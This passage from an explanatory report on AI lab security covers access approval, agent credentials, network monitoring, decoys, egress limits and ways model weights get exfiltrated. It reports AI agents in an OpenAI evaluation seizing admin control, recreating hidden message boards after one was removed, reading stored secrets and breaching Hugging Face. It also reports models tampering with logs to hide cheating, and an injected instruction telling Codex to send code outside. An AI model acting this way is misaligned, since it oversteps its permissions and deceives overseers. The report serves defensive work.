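An approver who has seen 500 legitimate requests and no bad ones will read the next one less carefully, and one who gets 30 requests in a day won't have time to read them properly. Adding a third approver may not help, since each will assume that the other two have checked the request. Reducing the number of requests works better, for example by letting a reviewed program do the routine jobs. A lab can also measure how attentive its approvers are by planting false requests. If approvers catch only 12 of 20 requests whose stated reason doesn't match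 the linked report, the second approval is a weaker barrier than the lab probably believed.

Even a careful approver sees only what the requester wrote, and an attacker who controls the engineer's laptop can write a convincing reason. The message in step 3 helps only if it goes through a channel that the attacker doesn't control. For the most sensitive files, the approver should confirm the request with the engineer by phone or in person.

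Two employees can also work together. If the requester chooses the approver, one accomplice is enough. If the system chooses at random among 12 approvers, an accomplice has a one-in-12 chance of getting each request, but the requester can keep withdrawing and resubmitting. After 12 tries, the chance that the accomplice has been chosen at least once is about 65 percent (1 − (11/12)¹²). The system should therefore log withdrawn requests, and someone other than the approvers should review repeated withdrawals. Anyone who can edit the list of approvers can defeat the system alone, so changes to the list should also require two people.

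Anthropic claims only that its two-party control makes the compromise of any one account less likely to expose the weights. The control is one of more than 100 in the company's ASL-3 programme, according to *Activating ASL3 Protections*. In May 2025 Anthropic also amended its policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the scope of ASL-3, having previously excluded only highly sophisticated ones under a state's control.

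The last gap is emergency access. If the approval system breaks while customers can't reach the model, engineers need another way in. Most companies keep a few emergency accounts for this, often called break-glass accounts. These bypass the normal checks, so an attacker who gets into one doesn't need to defeat anything else. A lab can keep each account's security key in one safe and its PIN in another, with different people able to open them, and have any login alert the whole security team. Someone should review each use the next working day and change the PIN. If engineers use an account often, say nine times in a month, the normal process needs fixing.

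Emergency accounts are only one kind of exception. Anthropic's listed next steps included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" and producing better figures on how promptly it closes them. Few companies publicly acknowledge having any exceptions, though it would be surprising if a lab of that size had none.

### Service accounts, API keys and AI agents

Most requests inside a lab come from programs, such as nightly tests that load a model, backup jobs that copy files and AI agents that edit code. Programs cannot touch a security key, so an engineer traditionally creates a service account, which is an identity for a program, and gives the program an API key, a secret string that it sends with each request. An API key works much like a password without a second factor. It often stays in a settings file for years because engineers are afraid to change it when nobody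 remembers what would stop working.

The alternative is to have the platform that runs the program confirm its identity. When the cluster's management software starts Tallow's nightly test, it signs a statement identifying the program and the machine it is running on. The test exchanges this statement for a credential that can read one model's weights for an hour, so no secret has to be stored in a file. A thief who copies the credential at a random moment has an average of 30 minutes to use it, compared with six months for a key that the lab replaces once a year.

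Short credential lifetimes don't help if a thief can keep obtaining new credentials. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and were using models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) takes the details from the company's August risk report. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and the contractors took no weights or customer data. A narrower key might have helped more than a faster response, since contractors doing labelling work on one model don't need access to another.

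Permissions are harder to narrow for AI agents, because an agent that can search everything is more useful. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) describes this problem for code. Like many companies, OpenAI keeps most of its code in a single repository, or monorepo. GitHub can restrict a connected program to chosen repositories, give it read-only access, and issue it tokens that expire after an hour. But these permissions apply to whole repositories, so an agent that needs one folder of a monorepo can read all the others. Required code review limits what an agent can change, but not what it can read. If two projects need different protection, the lab has to put them in separate repositories.

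Many agents also use an employee's login, as Codex did in the Hacktron case. The agent can then do everything the employee can, and the logs don't show which of them took an action. An agent with its own identity can have fewer rights than the person it works for, and the security team can cut it off without locking that person out. To do something beyond those rights, such as change a production system, it can file a request that a human approves with a key, as the Tallow engineer did. No agent should be able to approve its own request or another agent's.

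Erik Avakian, a former chief information security officer for Pennsylvania, told Plumb that companies should check the credential before the agent. They should find out whose identity the credential represents, which repositories it can read and write, and whether it can change automated workflows, read stored secrets or reach other connected systems. If nobody can answer quickly, he said, "that's probably the first problem to fix". The same questions apply to outside business software. In October 2026 a start-up called Cathedral exploited flaws in such software, using AI agents to get into some of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Anthropic said the agents had not reached source code or model weights, and that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

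## Network monitoring: what is recorded and how attacks are found

An attacker with a stolen session token looks like the employee it belongs to, so the lab has to detect the attacker by what they do next. This requires the network visibility specified in Anthropic's ASL-2 standard, down to what each device communicates with and how much data it sends. The information comes from telemetry, the records that devices, networks and services produce about their own activity.

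Network monitoring starts with a list of devices. When a device joins an office network, it usually requests an address from a server, which records the time and the device's hardware identifier. Tallow, the invented lab, can compare these records with its list of approved equipment to find devices that aren't on it. An intruder can avoid this check by copying a printer's identifier, but a printer connecting to the code servers would also be suspicious.

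### Five records of one upload

Suppose one of Tallow's laptops uploads 41 gigabytes to a file-sharing site in the middle of the night. Five sources hold a record of the upload or of what led to it.

| Source | Sample record |
|---|---|
| Connections | 02:14:07, laptop LT-412 to 203.0.113.40, 41 GB sent in 72 minutes |
| Domain-name lookups | 02:14:06, LT-412 looked up dropsite.example, answer 203.0.113.40 |
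| Web proxy | 02:14:07, LT-412 to dropsite.example, encrypted, 41 GB sent |
| Laptop | 02:14:05, user E-17, script backup.sh started an upload program, which read the folder "experiments" |
| Cloud and identity | 01:20 to 02:05, user E-17 read 310 files from the research store; last login 18:31 with a security key |

Routers produce the connection records, which show the addresses, times and amounts of data transferred. Encryption hides the contents of the traffic but not these details, so the records are useful even when all traffic is encrypted. They don't show which file was transferred or who transferred it.

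Domain-name lookups show the name behind a numeric address, which helps because thousands of sites can share one address. A lookup doesn't prove that any data moved. Some browsers encrypt their lookups and send them to an outside service, so the lab can't read them unless it makes its devices use its own lookup server.

A web proxy is a server that web traffic passes through on its way out of the network. For an encrypted connection, it normally records the site and the amount of data sent, but not the page or file. A lab can install its own certificate on every laptop so that the proxy can decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again. Some programs reject the lab's certificate. Passwords and session tokens also pass through the proxy in readable form, so an attacker who takes it over gets all of them.

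Monitoring software on laptops and servers records which programs start, who ran them and which files they open. It is the most informative source for the upload because it works before the data is encrypted. But malware with full control of a machine can switch it off, and many devices can't run it. *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on breaches that Google's incident-response firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, describes intruders who stay in routers and other devices at the network's edge because those devices can't run monitoring software. For such devices, a lab depends on connection records and whatever logs the devices can send.

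Cloud and identity logs come from the services that employees log in to, so they record activity even when the network traffic is encrypted. The logs show that E-17's account read 310 files, but not whether the engineer or a thief was using it, or where the files went afterwards.

Tallow needs accurate clocks to put these records in order and connect the reading of the files with the upload. If the research store's clock ran an hour fast, the files would appear to have been uploaded before anyone opened them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, written with agencies in the US, the UK and other countries, therefore recommends one time standard on all systems. It also ranks 16 log sources for companies that can't collect everything. Critical systems and data come first, followed by internet-facing services and identity servers, while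 staff computers are tenth and domain-name lookups thirteenth.

### From alert to containment

Here is how Tallow could handle the upload:

1. **Collection.** Every source sends its records to a central system within a minute. Routers report on long connections while they are still running, or the first sign of this one would arrive at 03:26.
2. **Rule.** At 02:32 the total passes 10 GB. A rule raises an alert because no Tallow device has used this site in the past 30 days.
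3. **Triage.** The analyst on call decides whether the alert deserves more time. Nobody has announced a transfer, and E-17 has never uploaded this much, so it does.
4. **Investigation.** The analyst finds the other records and phones the engineer, who was asleep and knows nothing about a backup script.
5. **Containment.** At 02:50 the analyst disconnects the laptop, ends the engineer's sessions and blocks the site, but leaves the laptop running so that investigators can examine its memory. About 20 GB has already gone.

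Monitoring most easily fails at triage, as it did before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an alert on 27 June about a port sweep, in which a program tries many entry points on a network to see which respond. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. Its agents were leaving messages for each other on Artifactory, a server meant to supply software packages, and using it to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

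On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the server and triggered an alert. Responders investigated and found an unauthorised user account and plugins that could run commands, which meant the agents had administrator control. OpenAI took the server offline, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents began exploiting a different flaw the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI stopped ExploitGym only after a third alert, on 19 July, about unusual requests to identity systems. Responders then removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories used for messages.

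The monitoring tool had therefore detected the activity two weeks before the break-in. The responders correctly traced it to a test of hacking skills, but they seem to have found that reassuring because such a test is supposed to produce traffic that looks like hacking. Triage has to establish both who is behind the activity and whether it is within permitted limits. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team had also observed the message board and the forbidden internet access about a month before the June alert, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the board's existence and significance in early July.

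### Rules, baselines and decoys

Tallow's alert came from a fixed rule, which describes bad behaviour in advance. Such rules are fast and easy to explain, but they catch only behaviour that somebody anticipated. An intruder who knows about the 10 GB limit can send 9 GB without triggering the alert. Rules that look for known malicious files and addresses also go out of date quickly. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, argues that such rules are no longer sufficient because attackers keep changing their infrastructure and write custom malware.

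Some intruders don't need malware. The Australian guidance describes Volt Typhoon, a group that has attacked critical infrastructure since mid-2021 almost entirely with tools already present in Windows. The tools are legitimate, but attackers use them in ways ordinary staff don't, such as copying the database that holds every account's password hashes. Detecting this requires a baseline of what each user and device normally does. Deviations could include an account that opens services it has never used, an account that logs in from two distant cities within an hour, or a laptop that starts connecting to other laptops.

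Baselines can catch attacks nobody has described, but they also produce alerts whenever someone changes jobs or works late. Intruders can also distort a baseline. Someone who increases a nightly upload by 5 percent a day can go from 1 GB to almost 19 GB in 60 days without any night looking very different from the last.

Decoys avoid much of this ambiguity. Tallow could leave a file named "weights-backup-final" in a folder that nobody has reason to open, or put an API key that unlocks nothing into an old settings file. Opening the file or trying the key raises an alert. The lab can therefore learn of a theft it missed when the thief later tries the key from outside. Legitimate programs sometimes open decoys too, so the lab has to exempt its backup software from the alerts and keep the internal AI assistant from indexing the decoys.

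The best experimental evidence on decoys comes from US government research. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes the Tularosa study, in which more than 130 professional security testers attacked a test network. When the network contained decoy machines, every participant triggered a decoy alert before breaking into a real machine. However, the network had 50 decoys and 50 real machines, and few companies would use such a high proportion of decoys. If 2 percent of machines are decoys and an intruder picks targets at random, the chance of hitting at least one decoy is about 10 percent after five machines and 87 percent after a hundred (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The participants also had only two days and faced no live defenders, so they had little reason to avoid detection.

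A sensible policy is to admit that decoys exist but tell very few people where they are. In trials by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, 90 percent of organisations preferred not to advertise their decoys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*. However, Tularosa participants who were warned of possible deception attacked twice as many decoys as those who weren't. In an earlier experiment, a team was told there were decoys on a network that had none, and it spent a long time looking for them and confidently identified several. The same team avoided detection after reading the decoy system's user guide, though it had to use slower methods.

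Decoys also have to look real. *PHANTOM* (2026) reports that three models of the scanners attackers use to find credentials flagged 39 percent of decoys made from templates, but 13 percent of decoys written to match the organisation's own systems. Those figures come from the same paper that proposes the tailored decoys. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (Das and Kundu, 2025) points out that no major login platform has adopted decoy passwords, which researchers proposed storing beside real ones in 2013. An intruder who goes straight to the right server won't touch any decoys, and ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* warns that decoys could create a false sense of security.

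### Why most alerts are false

Suppose Tallow's systems record 2,000,000 events a day, of which 2 are malicious, and its software detects 90 percent of malicious events. The software also raises an alert on some harmless events, and the share of harmless events that do this is the false-positive rate. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alert is genuine. With M for a malicious event and A for an alert:

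P(M | A) = P(M) × P(A | M) ÷ [P(M) × P(A | M) + P(not M) × P(A | not M)]

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share of alerts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 2,000 | 1.8 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 20 | 1.8 | 8% |
| 1 in a million | About 2 | 1.8 | 47% |

Even with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, only about one alert in 1,100 is genuine. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the lab needs 42 analysts working eight hours a day, and they will spend nearly all of that time on false alarms.

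This is the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how rare an event is when looking for it. Axelsson applied it to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving ten records. Even with perfect detection, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean that only about two-thirds of alarms were genuine. Lowering detection to 70 percent would reduce this only to 58 percent, so the share of genuine alarms depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. Axelsson had no experiments on security staff, but he cited research in power stations and paper mills suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

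The easiest of several ways to reduce false alerts is to apply a rule to fewer events. If only 500 events a day involve the store of model weights, a rule with a 0.1 percent false-positive rate produces one false alert every two days. This is a good reason to keep the weights in few places and let few people read them.

Requiring two signals before raising an alert also reduces false alarms. If a large upload and an unfamiliar program each occur in 0.1 percent of harmless events, and they are independent, both occur in one in a million. If each signal appears in 90 percent of attacks, requiring both lowers detection from 90 to 81 percent. In practice the signals are rarely independent. For example, an engineer starting a new project may use a new program to make a large upload.

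The lab can also use less sensitive rules than it might expect, because an intruder usually has to take several steps, such as finding a server, raising their permissions and copying files. If each of eight steps has an independent 30 percent chance of raising an alert, the lab has a 94 percent chance of noticing at least one (1 − 0.7⁸). An alert only helps if it comes before the last step.

Some companies now use language models to triage alerts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits such a system with finding the July intrusion by picking real signals out of daily noise and connecting them. If a model discarded 99 percent of Tallow's 2,000 false alerts and 5 percent of the true ones, analysts would have about 20 false alerts and 1.7 true ones to read each day, which is manageable. But intruders can choose some of the text in log records, such as file names, and could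 use it to mislead the model. A lab should therefore have people check a random sample of the alerts the model discards.

### Why research networks are hard to monitor

On a research network, staff may routinely copy two terabytes between clusters overnight, a transfer that would be an obvious problem if it came from an accountant's laptop. A limit low enough to catch theft would therefore also flag many people doing normal work. Researchers also change their code daily and start new kinds of jobs every week, so a baseline from last month may already be out of date.

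AI agents make this harder because they can produce thousands of requests while an analyst reads one alert, and they can find uses for permitted tools that nobody expected. After OpenAI dealt with the first message board, its agents made another by writing messages into folder names on the same package server. Many research workloads also shared one credential for that server by design, which makes it harder to tell from the server's log which agent did what. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July.

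Tallow could require researchers to declare what each job will access before it starts. For a training job, they might list one dataset to read, one store to write to and no other connections. The monitoring system would then compare the job's activity with this declaration instead of with last month's average, so it would raise an alert for a single request to another site but not for a two-terabyte copy to the declared store. This requires a separate identity for each job or agent, and some discipline from researchers, who will be tempted to declare that their job may contact everything.

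Attackers can also move too quickly for people to review alerts before responding. Mandiant found that when one criminal group broke in and passed its access to another, the median time between the break-in and the handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first response to attacks this fast has to be automatic, but stopping a job by mistake is expensive. If a training run uses 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each, an hour's interruption costs $20,000. Automatic shutdown is therefore best reserved for alerts that are rarely wrong, such as the use of a decoy credential. Other alerts can trigger a milder step, such as cutting off the job's access to other machines.

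### How long intruders go unnoticed

Security firms call the time between the start of an intrusion and its discovery the dwell time. In the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers hired under false identities. Companies found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of all cases. An outside party told them in 34 percent, and the attacker told them in 14 percent.

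In 44 percent of ransomware cases, the attackers announced themselves to demand a ransom, which shortens the overall median. Someone who has copied model weights or training methods may want the theft to stay undiscovered, so 122 days is a better guide for an AI lab than 14.

Both figures cover only companies that called in Mandiant. They leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered, which makes dwell time look shorter than it is. They also leave out small incidents that a company's own staff stopped within an hour, which makes it look longer, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The rise from 11 to 14 days may also reflect a different mix of cases, since Mandiant attributes it largely to long-running espionage and North Korean workers.

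Even the shorter figure is long compared with the hours it can take to copy model weights out over a fast connection. A lab that needs two weeks to notice an intruder has to rely on other controls, such as limits on outgoing traffic.

### Protecting and keeping the logs

Intruders delete logs to remove evidence, so each machine should immediately send its records to a central store. Someone who later takes over the machine can then erase only the local copy. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends putting the store on a separate part of the network, backing it up and letting very few people change or delete anything in it. The research network's administrators should not have permission to change or delete these records.

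A lab can also make changes to its records detectable by including in each batch a hash of the previous batch. Altering an old record then breaks the chain from that point on. Someone who controls the whole store could recompute every later hash, so the lab should keep a copy of the latest one somewhere else. Besides deleting records, an intruder can stop a machine from sending any, so Mandiant advises setting an alert for logs that end unexpectedly.

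The monitoring system itself needs protection. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents were able to read 956 stored secrets inside the company, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. OpenAI also found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide that they had cheated on a task. A lab therefore needs a record that comes from a system the agent can't write to, rather than the agent's own account of its work.

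Companies often delete logs too soon. They commonly keep them for 90 days, but intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden access program that spies install on network devices, lasted 393 days on average. By the time a company discovers an intrusion of that length, the record of how the intruder got in has been gone for ten months. The company may then have to assume and disclose the worst. According to the Australian guidance, discovering an incident can take up to 18 months, so that is a reasonable minimum for keeping records of logins, permission changes and access to model weights.

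Tallow's event logs need relatively little storage. At one kilobyte per event, 2,000,000 events a day come to about 1.1 terabytes over 18 months, less than one copy of a large model. Connection records from a training cluster can outnumber these events by thousands to one, so the lab might keep full records for a few weeks and only daily totals for each pair of machines after that.

### The privacy objection

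Employees have good reasons to dislike network monitoring. A proxy that decrypts their traffic can expose medical results, bank details and messages to a union. Even without decryption, DNS lookup records can show a curious manager that an employee looked up a clinic or law firm. Monitoring can also deter employees from contacting a regulator or journalist about safety problems at the lab, which would harm the public as well as the employees.

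Most detection doesn't need the contents of anyone's messages. Every step in the Tallow example up to the phone call used only times, amounts, program names and file access. This is a better defence of monitoring than the usual one, that the company owns the equipment and staff agreed to monitoring when they joined, because someone who needs the job can't easily refuse. Where decryption is worthwhile, the lab can confine it to research servers, which have no reason to carry personal traffic, and exempt banking and health sites on laptops.

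The lab can also provide a separate guest network for personal phones and keep no lookup records for it. Personal phones with company software on them are harder to handle, and the Australian guidance recommends legal advice on what a company may log from them, since the law may restrict data such as location. Searches of the logs also need limits. At Tallow, an analyst who wants a named person's history has to cite an open case and get a second person's approval, and the system records the search where neither can delete it.

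## Limiting outbound traffic

If a lab typically needs two weeks to notice an intruder, copying the model weights should take longer than two weeks. The lab can slow the theft by controlling egress, the traffic leaving its network. It can restrict where data goes, how fast it leaves, or both.

### Segments and allowlists

Egress rules need a boundary where they can be enforced, so the lab first divides its network into segments with a gateway between them. Tallow, the invented lab, has separate segments for office laptops, research jobs, test environments and the servers that hold model weights. Malware on a laptop can then attack other laptops directly, but it has to pass a gateway to reach the weights. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists among its controls segmentation and a rule that rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, even with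 valid credentials.

Many networks let a machine contact any outside address unless a rule forbids it. Under deny by default, the gateway blocks everything except the destinations on an approved list, called an allowlist. When a research job at Tallow tries to download a software package, the gateway does the following:

1. It identifies the job and the site it wants to reach.
2. It looks for an allowlist entry that covers both.
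3. If there is one, it opens the connection. If not, it refuses and tells the engineer which site it blocked.
4. It logs the attempt in either case.

A blocklist is weaker than an allowlist because it stops only destinations already known to be bad, and a thief can register a new domain in minutes. The two can work together. The sample Codex configuration in *Codex CLI Network Security* (Vaughan, 2026) allows a few public code and package sites and every address under the company's internal domain. It also blocks two sites that people use to pass on text and data, and the block overrides the allowlist.

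Long allowlists remove much of the protection. Vaughan describes a preset for the web version of Codex that allows access to more than 70 package registries, code hosts and similar sites. If Tallow allows a code-hosting site so that engineers can download from it, a thief with an account there may be able to upload stolen data to it. Tallow can allow only downloads, or keep its own copies of the packages so that most jobs don't need outside access.

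Entries that use IP addresses are also less precise than they look. According to OpenAI's *IP egress ranges*, a list of the addresses its products connect from, such an entry identifies traffic from OpenAI's network but not which user or workspace sent it.

### Approving exceptions

Researchers will regularly need a site that isn't on the approved list. At Tallow, the request names the site, the job, the data involved, an owner and an end date. Someone on the security team decides, because a colleague on the same project would be under the same deadline pressure to approve it. In October 2024, Anthropic planned a similar process in which engineers would define all new production infrastructure in code and the security team would review changes. Keeping network rules in code records each rule's author, reviewer and date, and lets a program compare the approved rules with those running on the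 gateway.

Slow approvals encourage people to go around the rules. In a forum post titled *Cannot Access OpenAI API (api.openai.com) Due to Paused Network Egress Policy*, a user of Palantir's data platform Foundry says that Palantir's security team had paused the rule that let a project reach OpenAI's models. The user asks how to get it unblocked and whether there are workarounds. A lab's engineers are at least as able to find workarounds, so answering most requests the same day is worth the staff time.

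Exceptions pile up because people complain when a connection stops working but not when an unused one stays open. If Tallow approves ten a week and never removes any, it will have 520 after a year. If each expires after 90 days and owners renew a third of them, the number levels off at about 190. Exceptions that the gateway's log shows nobody has used for two months are easy to remove. Broad exceptions are more urgent, since a single rule allowing "any destination", added during an outage, can make all the other restrictions ineffective.

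### Four kinds of barrier

| Barrier | What it restricts | What can still leave | Cost to researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall rule | Numeric addresses and types of connection | Anything sent to an approved address | Low. New jobs sometimes fail until someone adds a rule |
| Filtering proxy | Site names, and contents if it decrypts the traffic | Data disguised as a normal request to an approved site | Moderate. Connections are slower and some tools stop working |
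| One-way link into the network | Direction | Nothing over that link | High. There is no live access to outside services |
| No outside connection | All network traffic | Whatever people carry out | Highest. Every update and result needs a manual transfer |

A proxy only helps if programs can't avoid it. According to NVIDIA's *Which AI agent runtime blocks all outbound network connections by default*, its OpenShell product runs each AI agent in a sandbox (a closed environment) where a proxy intercepts every outgoing connection and refuses any that the policy doesn't list. Because the proxy is inside the sandbox, a sensible lab would add a firewall outside the sandbox in case an agent gets past the proxy.

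A one-way link, or data diode, physically allows data to travel in only one direction. In a common design, one end of an optical fibre has only a light source and the other has only a sensor, so data cannot travel backwards even if someone steals a password or gets a setting wrong. The sender cannot receive confirmation that a file arrived, so it has to add redundant data or send the file more than once. A server that answers customers also needs an outward link, which needs its own limits. RAND uses diodes in its design for data centres that only run finished models. The design's limited connectivity and fixed software would be hard to accept in research, where people change the software every day.

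A network with no outside connection is called air-gapped. When a researcher on one needs a new software library, someone has to download it elsewhere, scan it and carry it in. If that takes half a day, a project that needs 20 libraries, one at a time, loses two working weeks.

### Why the size of the weights helps

A lab's inference servers run its model for customers. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) suggests that, because model weights are so large, a lab might be able to cap the total data leaving these servers at a level high enough to serve customers but too low for an attacker to get the weights out, even with full control of the servers.

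The basic calculation is:

time = size ÷ bandwidth

A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, if each parameter is stored in one byte. Sending it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second and 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

Even 93 days is less than the median time that espionage intruders went unnoticed in 2025, which Mandiant put at 122 days. But a thief who copies weights at full speed for three months is easier to notice than one who reads a few emails, particularly with alerts for unusual transfers. A cap also limits the loss if detection is reasonably quick. If Tallow caps the link at 10 megabits per second and cuts the thief off after two days, the thief has 22 percent of the file, which is probably worth far less than 22 percent of the full model's value.

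The cap on outbound traffic has to be enforced somewhere the attacker can't change it. An attacker who controls the inference server can remove a limit set there. A separate gateway is better, and a link whose hardware can't exceed the cap is better still.

### Compression

A thief can compress a model's weights before sending them. Companies already compress models two to four times to run them more cheaply, but the compressed models still have to run quickly. A thief doesn't need that speed and can spend time and computing power repairing the model afterwards.

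In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), Brown, Rivera and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced groups of weights with entries from a small table of typical patterns, which cut storage from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. They then retrained the damaged model on a billion tokens (word pieces), a tiny fraction of its original training data. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. At 1.15 bits per parameter, the one-terabyte model would shrink to about 144 gigabytes. Sending it would take 32 hours instead of 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second, and 13 days instead of 93 at 1 megabit per second.

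The results were less alarming for a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, whose score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at about 1.5 bits per parameter, though Brown and colleagues retrained it on much less data. Their claim that compression can reach 100 times or more is based on how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals, not on how well that model worked afterwards. A lab should still plan for a thief who can shrink its weights about tenfold, since compression methods are likely to improve.

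Making the weights harder to compress increased the resources needed to compress them by only 3 to 10 percent. A hidden watermark recording when and where a copy was made worked better, although it can only help trace stolen weights, not prevent the theft. The watermark survived further training, but Brown and colleagues didn't test it against deliberate removal.

### Output that has to leave anyway

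An attacker who controls an inference server can also hide pieces of the weights in the model's replies and collect them through fake customer accounts. Brown and colleagues estimate how long this takes with the formula

T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

Here T is the time in days, M the size of the model in bits and c the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits each account receives a day, N the number of accounts, and s the share of the output that can carry hidden data. Their example is a 3.6-terabyte model, 200,000 accounts and a share of one tenth, which gives these times:

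| Daily output per account | Full weights | Weights compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of audio | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |

Images and audio make the theft far faster because they contain much more data than text. A lab can therefore run the language model on servers that send out only text, and have other machines turn the text into speech.

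Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1 percent chance of detection per day, which gives the thief an 83 percent chance of finishing the 188-day theft (0.999¹⁸⁸). That may be too pessimistic. If the lab has an even chance of noticing within 122 days, as in Mandiant's espionage cases, the thief's chance falls to about 34 percent. Both figures assume that sending data faster doesn't raise the risk of being caught, which is too favorable to the thief.

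The cap can't be lower than normal traffic. If 100 million people each receive ten pages a day, the text comes to about three terabytes a day, almost the size of the weights in this example. In a discussion under Greenblatt's post, a commenter defending the proposal writes that the two sizes are reasonably likely to be comparable, and that the method depends on this.

The lab can set a lower cap if it compresses replies on the secure side and decompresses them on an outside machine before they reach the customer. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers more briefly, then compressed the result to about 3 percent of the original size. At that ratio, the text for all 100 million people would fit through a link of about 8 megabits per second instead of 280. Stealing the full 3.6-terabyte model would then take about 40 days, even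 if the thief used the whole link and no customer got an answer. However, customers would receive shortened answers, and the extra processing costs money.

They also tried a much more extreme method, in which a small model outside the boundary asks a large one inside ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits have to leave. The small model then solved some problems it had failed before. But on several tests it did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the improvement came from thinking longer. The method isn't ready to replace normal replies.

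Another defence is to check replies for hidden data. Hiding data in a reply means changing some of its words, so a second system with the same weights can recompute what the model would have written and flag replies that differ too much. Small differences are normal because computers round numbers differently, and a thief could still hide a little data within them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) tested such checks on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it had built a prototype check that runs on live customer traffic. While building it, the company began adding cryptographic signatures to its internal traffic, which exposed one rare, harmless error.

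### Other ways out

Capping each link separately can still leave the total high. If Tallow has 20 gateways and limits each to 10 megabits per second, a thief who can use all of them gets 200 megabits per second and finishes the one-terabyte copy in 11 hours. Backups and cloud storage are easy to forget because they move large files every night. Anthropic's February 2026 report includes a control that stops anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. Labs that offer their models through several cloud providers also have to deliver the weights to those providers, so they need at least one fast route. That route should carry only encrypted files to fixed destinations, and open only when two people approve.

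Weights can also leave on a disk. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* describes the internet connection as the only remaining exit if a data centre's physical security is perfect, though it never quite is. Someone who copies a terabyte to a drive and carries it out in ten minutes moves data as fast as a connection of about 13 gigabits per second. Brown and colleagues exclude this attacker from their model. A lab that tightens its network limits therefore has more reason to check the people and equipment leaving the building.

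Bandwidth limits don't protect secrets of a few kilobytes, such as a file of passwords, because a single request can send them out. The software developer Simon Willison highlights an example from OpenAI's documentation in which a bug report contains an instruction for Codex to run a command that sends the latest code change to an outside site. An allowlist can block that request if the site isn't on the list, so a lab needs an allowlist to protect small files as well as a bandwidth cap to protect large ones.

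### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

Anthropic's October 2024 list of planned safeguards didn't include bandwidth limits. By May 2025 the company had introduced them for the environments that hold its weights, and its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls them preliminary and more experimental than its other controls. The company aimed to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had broken into much of the company would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being caught. An early benefit was that engineers had to find out what data was leaving and why, which also improved detection.

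The February 2026 report claims that the limits make theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. Anthropic doesn't publish the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take, though publishing them would help a thief plan one.

In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks. By May 2026, after early discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. It continued anyway, and in October it reported that it had built prototype environments and run work in them, mainly to measure how much productivity fell. It had not focused on matching physical security. It planned to move some inference systems into isolated environments in the near future. This makes sense as a first step because those systems change less than research does.

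Less is known about OpenAI. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had adopted a "deny-by-default egress policy" to protect its model weights, as quoted by Design & Reuse, a chip-industry site. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes internal systems that stay offline without approval, and SiliconANGLE adds that parts of the infrastructure are air-gapped. All three sites rely on the Financial Times report, so they don't confirm one another. How strict the policy is depends on how many exceptions the company grants.

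### Rules for the lab's own software

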